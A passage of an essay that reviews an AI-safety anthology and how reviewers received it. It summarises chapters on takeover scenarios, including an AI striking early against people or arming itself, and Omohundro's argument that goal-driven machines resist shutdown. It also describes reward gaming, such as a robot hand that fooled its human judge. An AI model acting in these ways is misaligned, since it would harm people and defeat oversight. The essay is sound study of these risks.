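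James Miller borrows the idea of a beneficial addiction from economics. Somebody who enjoys mathematics, for example, gets better at it with practice and so enjoys it more. A superintelligence might seek out such habits, and Miller wants researchers to look for ones that would also make people better off. McCluskey thought this would matter only if designers could influence a machine's goals in some ways but not others, which he found a bizarre assumption. Olle Häggström asks whether people could safely use a hostile AI that does nothing but answer questions.

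Gus Bekdash derives 22 principles for AI from the ways people have kept one another in check. He argues that machines should have limited influence, differ from one another and eventually die, after which they would go to an artificial heaven. The heaven makes sense only for a machine that fears death much as people do. The limits on influence are more promising, but Bekdash relies on worldwide laws to enforce them, and McCluskey found his optimism about that "unsettling".

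Edward Frenkel argues that the mental health of people who program powerful machines matters for everybody's safety. This is relevant to AI because a safe design still depends on the person who implements it. In an unusually personal chapter, he describes how he dissociated, or cut himself off from his feelings, after a trauma, and how this affected his life as a mathematician.

### Many routes to catastrophe

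In the last chapter, Kevin Warwick argues in general terms that smart machines threaten humanity. He rejects the idea that a machine could never understand anything, and says it would understand in its own way. Kaj Sotala is much more specific about how things could go wrong.

The usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, has many steps. Critics reply that a story with so many steps is unlikely. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala answers that there are many such stories and any one of them would be enough. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 10%, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If any one of the three would cause it, the probability is

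1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 1 − 0.729 ≈ 27%.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses these terms for the two kinds of calculation.

The 27% figure depends on the routes being independent, but in practice they share causes. If every route requires an AI that does not care about people, and engineers learn to avoid building one, all the routes close at once. If three routes always open and close together, the total is only 10%. Sotala's point still holds, because adding a route can never lower the total, but how much it raises the total depends on what the routes have in common.

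He also distinguishes two levels of power. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is enough of a lead in technology and other resources for an AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds the *major strategic advantage*, enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. An AI could reach the lower level without being superintelligent. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, his summary of the chapter, he names manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as abilities that might suffice. A machine could therefore be dangerous while excelling in only one or two dimensions of intelligence, which also answers people who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions.

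The lower level also changes when an AI might turn on people. A single AI that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait, but if several AIs are competing, waiting may let a rival move first. An AI with a 5% chance of success today and a 2% chance next year would do better to act today, and might cause enormous damage even if it failed. In another of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over one task after another because the machines do them well, until people depend on the machines without any attack having taken place. This is close to the slow danger that Joy described in 2000, although Sotala treats it as one possibility among many.

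McCluskey expected the chapter to make uncertain readers more uncertain, but not to persuade people who were confident that AI is safe. That seems fair, because somebody who thinks every route requires technology that is centuries away can accept all of Sotala's arithmetic and still be confident.

### Torres's case for rule by a friendly machine

In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Phil Torres (2019), who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argues that technologies such as bioengineering are giving individuals and small groups the power to do damage that once only states could do. Some scholars want governments to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres argues that the same technologies weaken governments and may leave them unable to enforce the law at all. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a worldwide "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence.

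The argument leans on a calculation. If each of N people has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For example, if a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With five thousand such people, it is over 99%.

McCluskey objected that the risks are not independent, so assuming independence drastically overstates the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers a cheap way to make a doomsday weapon, and that each of the thousand people has a 1% chance of using it if it is discovered and no chance otherwise. Each person's overall risk is still one in a thousand, but the chance of catastrophe is now about 10% instead of 63%, and adding more people hardly raises it. A 10% chance of catastrophe would still be terrible,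 so the objection weakens Torres's numbers more than the underlying worry. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to prevent the dangerous discovery or stop it from spreading.

McCluskey preferred Bostrom's later treatment of the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers the possibility that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated by default. Bostrom's examples include threats from malicious individuals, such as home biology kits that let almost anyone kill millions, and threats from states, such as weapons that give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first.

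Torres's remedy requires a reliably friendly superintelligence, so people would have to solve the control problem before they could use it. Torres accepts this and wants research on control to come first. But if people got the solution slightly wrong, they would have given a flawed machine power over the whole world, with nobody left to correct it. Andro Pavuna, who reviewed the anthology for a Croatian journal of international studies, remarked that most of the rest of the book contradicts Torres's idea.

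### Military AI

Maurizio Tinnirello sees states as the main danger. He uses offensive realism, a theory of international relations which holds that states compete for power because no world government protects them. One country builds military AI because it fears its rivals, they do the same, and all end up less safe. States would find it hard to agree on the friendly superintelligence that Torres proposes, since each would distrust a machine built by a rival.

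Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings since 2014, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Tinnirello's theory predicts this sort of reluctance.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that a self-improving AI would have its own reasons to develop military technology. Whatever its final goal, weapons would help it survive possible enemies, including rival AI projects, governments and other AIs. This extends Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals from gathering resources to fighting over them. Shulman's reply also applies, since an AI that doubts it would win may prefer to bargain. Rules written for governments would do little to stop an AI from arming itself without government approval.

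## How was the book received, and how well did it represent AI safety in 2018?

At least six people reviewed the anthology, most of them favourably, but the reviewers disagreed about how connected its chapters are. In May 2019 a reviewer for *International Affairs*, the journal of the British think tank Chatham House, wrote that "the chapters speak to each other". McCluskey saw few signs that the contributors knew what the others had written. Pavuna advised readers to pick the new chapters that interested them, because those chapters are unconnected.

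### The reviewers

Some of the warmest praise came from people close to the book. Häggström, who wrote a chapter, admitted a "vested interest" in a September 2018 blog post and advised readers to take his words with a grain of salt. He predicted that the book would quickly become essential reading, though he found the quality uneven and had not yet read every chapter in detail. Routledge's page for the book quotes a more enthusiastic passage, in which he predicts that people will "immediately" recognise it as indispensable, and identifies him only as a professor at Chalmers University. Jacek Zurada, who also endorses the book on that page, mentions that he is Yampolskiy's colleague at Louisville.

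Michaël Trazzi, then at Sorbonne University in Paris, read all 28 chapters for his LessWrong review, which Häggström recommended as more systematic than his own. Trazzi was also working with Yampolskiy at about that time. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, August 2018) proposed making a general AI safer by limiting its memory and computing power, or having it make deliberate mistakes, so that its abilities would not far exceed people's. Despite this connection, Trazzi thought Brin's essay weak, said that Walker's chapter did not address AI safety, and felt that Warwick was discussing problems from twenty years earlier. Overall, though, he was satisfied that the book had given him a general view of the field.

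McCluskey was more critical and found the chapters uneven in quality and importance. He ranked them by how much they might help with the largest risks from AI, and skipped some of the less important ones. He had read unpublished work by Drexler, which helps explain why he ranked Drexler's chapter first, whereas Trazzi found it hard to follow.

Pavuna, who reviewed the book for the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije*, called it a good start and praised Yampolskiy for including so many people from the social sciences and humanities. Pavuna had written his doctoral dissertation on how mass data collection threatens democracy. The issue is dated 2019, but he mentions the pandemic, so he must have finished the review later.

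The other two verdicts come from extracts that Routledge prints to sell the book, and a publisher has little reason to quote criticism. The *International Affairs* reviewer calls it a must-read for computer scientists, security experts and students, and expects it to interest hackers and intelligence agencies too. J. Beidler, a retired professor at the University of Scranton, calls it a comprehensive look at an emerging field and considers the book best suited to specialists. In a 2016 review for the library magazine *Choice*, quoted by Akademibokhandeln, Beidler had recommended Yampolskiy's previous book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, to a wider audience, from advanced undergraduates to professionals.

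Pavuna, by contrast, thought the anthology's main purpose was to bring the subject to the general public. The right audience depends on the chapter. Anyone can read Brin's chapter, but Trazzi found Jilk's too technical for non-experts and struggled with the one by Loreggia and colleagues because he did not know CP-nets.

The reviewers' interests also affected their opinions of individual chapters. Chessen's report on machine propaganda struck Häggström more than any other reprint that was new to him, and Pavuna considered it the most relevant reprint for political scientists. Trazzi found it insightful but too focused on the short term, and McCluskey thought its policy advice was uninspired. Torres's case for rule by a friendly machine made Trazzi take the idea more seriously, but McCluskey thought Torres got important details wrong.

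### Do the chapters speak to each other?

The *International Affairs* reviewer names security, artificial intelligence and safety as the book's three themes, which just repeats the words of the title. The book has two parts, and neither is organised by theme. McCluskey guessed that the chapters mostly follow the order in which people wrote them. That is true of Part I, but the contents list on Routledge's page shows that Part II is in alphabetical order by first author, from Bekdash to Warwick, so a chapter on securing robots comes between one on addicted superintelligences and one on voting. The chapters by Tinnirello, Torres, and Turchin and Denkenberger are all about power and conflict, but they are together only because of the alphabetical order.

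The reprinted texts are closely related. Kurzweil answers Joy, and Trazzi noticed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky respond to Kurzweil and cite Omohundro. He was pleased that later chapters in Part I repeatedly cite earlier ones. But these links reflect the texts' influence more than the editing, since their authors wrote them for publication elsewhere.

As the title of Part II, "Responses of Scholars", suggests, some of the new chapters build on the old ones. Sotala starts from Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and Turchin and Denkenberger extend Omohundro's argument to weapons. The new chapters engage much less with one another. Some contributors knew what others were writing, since Häggström, Miller, Sotala and Torres had met in Gothenburg to discuss their work. But Tinnirello's account of rivalry between states raises an obvious problem for Torres's plan, and an editor could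 have asked each to answer the other.

*AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), shows what this might have looked like. It covers research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. It reports Drexler's view that such a system need not be an agent with goals of its own, then Bostrom's worry that people would find agents too useful not to build. It also reports an argument by Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly that an AI modelled on the human brain would be safer, because people already know a lot about human drives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it could be less safe, partly because a rough imitation of a brain might lack the safeguards of a real one. Jilk and colleagues counter that it won't be easy to prove things about any kind of AGI. All of these people have chapters in the anthology,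 but a reader could finish it without learning that they disagree on these questions.

McCluskey is mostly right about the new chapters, and *International Affairs* is right about the old ones at most. McCluskey saw a modest group of authors who agree with Bostrom enough to share a scientific paradigm, but he compared the other half of the book to asking medieval peasants about airplane safety.

Pavuna also liked the variety. He thought engineers had too much say over AI and called it bold of Yampolskiy to present the field as strictly interdisciplinary, though he found it unclear which disciplines should be included. He has a point, since programmers have no special knowledge of how states behave or whose values should count. But a mix of disciplines helps most when people work on the same problem and correct one another, and the book left readers to do most of the work of comparing and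 correcting its contributors' views.

McCluskey also judged the book by a narrower standard than its title suggests. He asked why it included the chapters on voting and robot security. A chapter on robots that strangers can take over fits in a book called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, though these chapters may do little about the largest risks from AI.

### How the contents compare with the field

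Everitt and colleagues finished their survey in May 2018, two months before the anthology came out. They compared the research agendas of several groups and found seven recurring clusters of problems. Most of the anthology's chapters fit into one of these clusters.

| Problem | The question | Main chapters in the anthology |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers give an AI the right goals? | Bostrom and Yudkowsky; Tegmark; Soares; Loreggia and colleagues; Prasad; Umbrello and De Bellis |
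| Reliability | Will the AI keep those goals? | Omohundro; Herd and colleagues; Jilk |
| Corrigibility | Will it let people fix their mistakes? | Part of Soares |
| Security | Can it withstand attackers? | Kurakin and colleagues; Kuznetsov and colleagues; Portugal and colleagues |
| Safe learning | Can it avoid disasters while it is still learning? | None |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | None |
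| Societal consequences | How will it affect law, the economy, politics and war? | Joy; Chessen; Bostrom; Tinnirello; Torres; Turchin and Denkenberger |

The anthology is strongest on societal consequences, the last row of the table, where most research groups were weak. According to Everitt and colleagues, only the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, had an agenda broad enough to cover them.

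The anthology is weakest on experiments with learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed five problems that researchers could already study in the machine learning systems of the day. Systems may cause harmful side effects, game their rewards, do something disastrous while exploring, or fail in situations unlike their training. The fifth problem is how to supervise work that is too expensive for people to check in full. A boat-racing program that Amodei and Jack Clark described the same year gamed its rewards by driving in circles and crashing into things, which earned more reward than finishing the race.

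The choice of authors partly explains the gap. Soares and Tegmark, both in Part I, each helped write one of the agendas in the survey, but nobody in Part II wrote any of them.

### Problems without the newest answers

In several places the anthology explains a problem well but leaves out the attempted solutions that Everitt and colleagues describe. For example, Omohundro argues that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a partial solution in which the machine is unsure what its goal is.

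Suppose a robot is considering a plan whose value to its owner is u. The robot doesn't know u, but thinks that +10 and −10 are equally likely. If it carries out the plan without asking, the expected value is 0, and if it switches itself off, the value is also 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, an owner who judges correctly will allow only the good plan, and the expected value is

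½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the robot is already certain that u is 10, because it then has nothing to learn from the owner. If the owner decides wrongly with probability q, the expected value falls to 5 − 10q, so at q = ½ the robot gains nothing by asking. Everitt and colleagues note that researchers disagreed about whether a machine that ignores a badly judged shutdown command is a success or a failure of this approach.

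Soares discusses learning from labelled examples mostly in theory. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method that worked on simulated robots and video games. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

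P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, for example, P is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the person's choices, and the first program then learns to earn as much of this reward as it can. Everitt and colleagues point out that this lets someone with no expertise teach a program behaviour that would be difficult to write down as a rule.

This became the most important omission. Developers later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. The anthology's contributors could hardly have predicted that, and its new chapters were already under discussion a few months after Christiano's paper appeared. Soares's chapter is still useful for understanding what can go wrong with the method. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand that was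 supposed to grasp an object learned to earn good ratings by placing itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it.

The survey also describes a practical counterpart to Jilk's idea of a separate program that blocks an agent's bad actions. A standard game-playing program makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. William Saunders and colleagues used human examples to train a detector to block such mistakes before they happened. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. Because the detector learned from examples, it lacked the proofs Jilk wanted for his filter. Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of particular neural networks, but those networks had only 300 units of the kind they analysed.

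It would be unfair to blame Yampolskiy much for the anthology's coverage of intelligibility. Research on what happens inside neural networks had become a major part of AI safety by 2026, but in 2018 Everitt and colleagues gave it one paragraph. Hindsight also makes some of his better choices look more far-sighted than they may have been. The anthology has at least one chapter each on attacks on models, machine-made propaganda, military AI and the release of powerful models, all of which became important practical questions.

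### When did the authors expect superintelligence?

Pavuna noticed that very few of the authors discuss how close superintelligence might be. The estimates he found were 2020, 2045 and several centuries from now. He thought even human-level AI was in the distant future, and that some chapters bordered on science fiction.

The wide range was typical of the time. Everitt and colleagues report that Kurzweil expected AGI around 2029. In a survey by Müller and Bostrom, different groups of experts gave median answers between 2040 and 2050. Another survey asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. Individual estimates ranged from a few years to never.

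The forecast of 2020 was wrong, and progress since then has made "centuries" much harder to defend. Many of the book's arguments, including Omohundro's and Jilk's, don't depend on the date, but the proposed remedies are more sensitive to it. Torres's friendly ruler and Bekdash's worldwide laws are much more plausible with a century to prepare than with ten years.

### Use in teaching

Universities were already teaching related subjects when the anthology came out. Everitt and colleagues mention a 2017 course on AI safety at Stanford and a 2018 course on AGI at MIT. There is no clear evidence that any course has assigned the anthology, though the *International Affairs* reviewer recommended it to students. Teachers may have had little need for the book, because most of the reprinted texts, including Omohundro's paper, are available online.

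The book would also be awkward to teach from, because a teacher would have to choose a reading order, explain which authors disagree and fill in the background that the new chapters assume. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) as a textbook. It starts with an overview of catastrophic risks and the basics of machine learning, then covers the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, ethics and governance. It is much easier for a beginner, although a student who wants to see how Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom made their own arguments would still need to read the originals.

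Some of the new chapters have found readers separately from the book. A Polish translation of Sotala's chapter came out in 2024.
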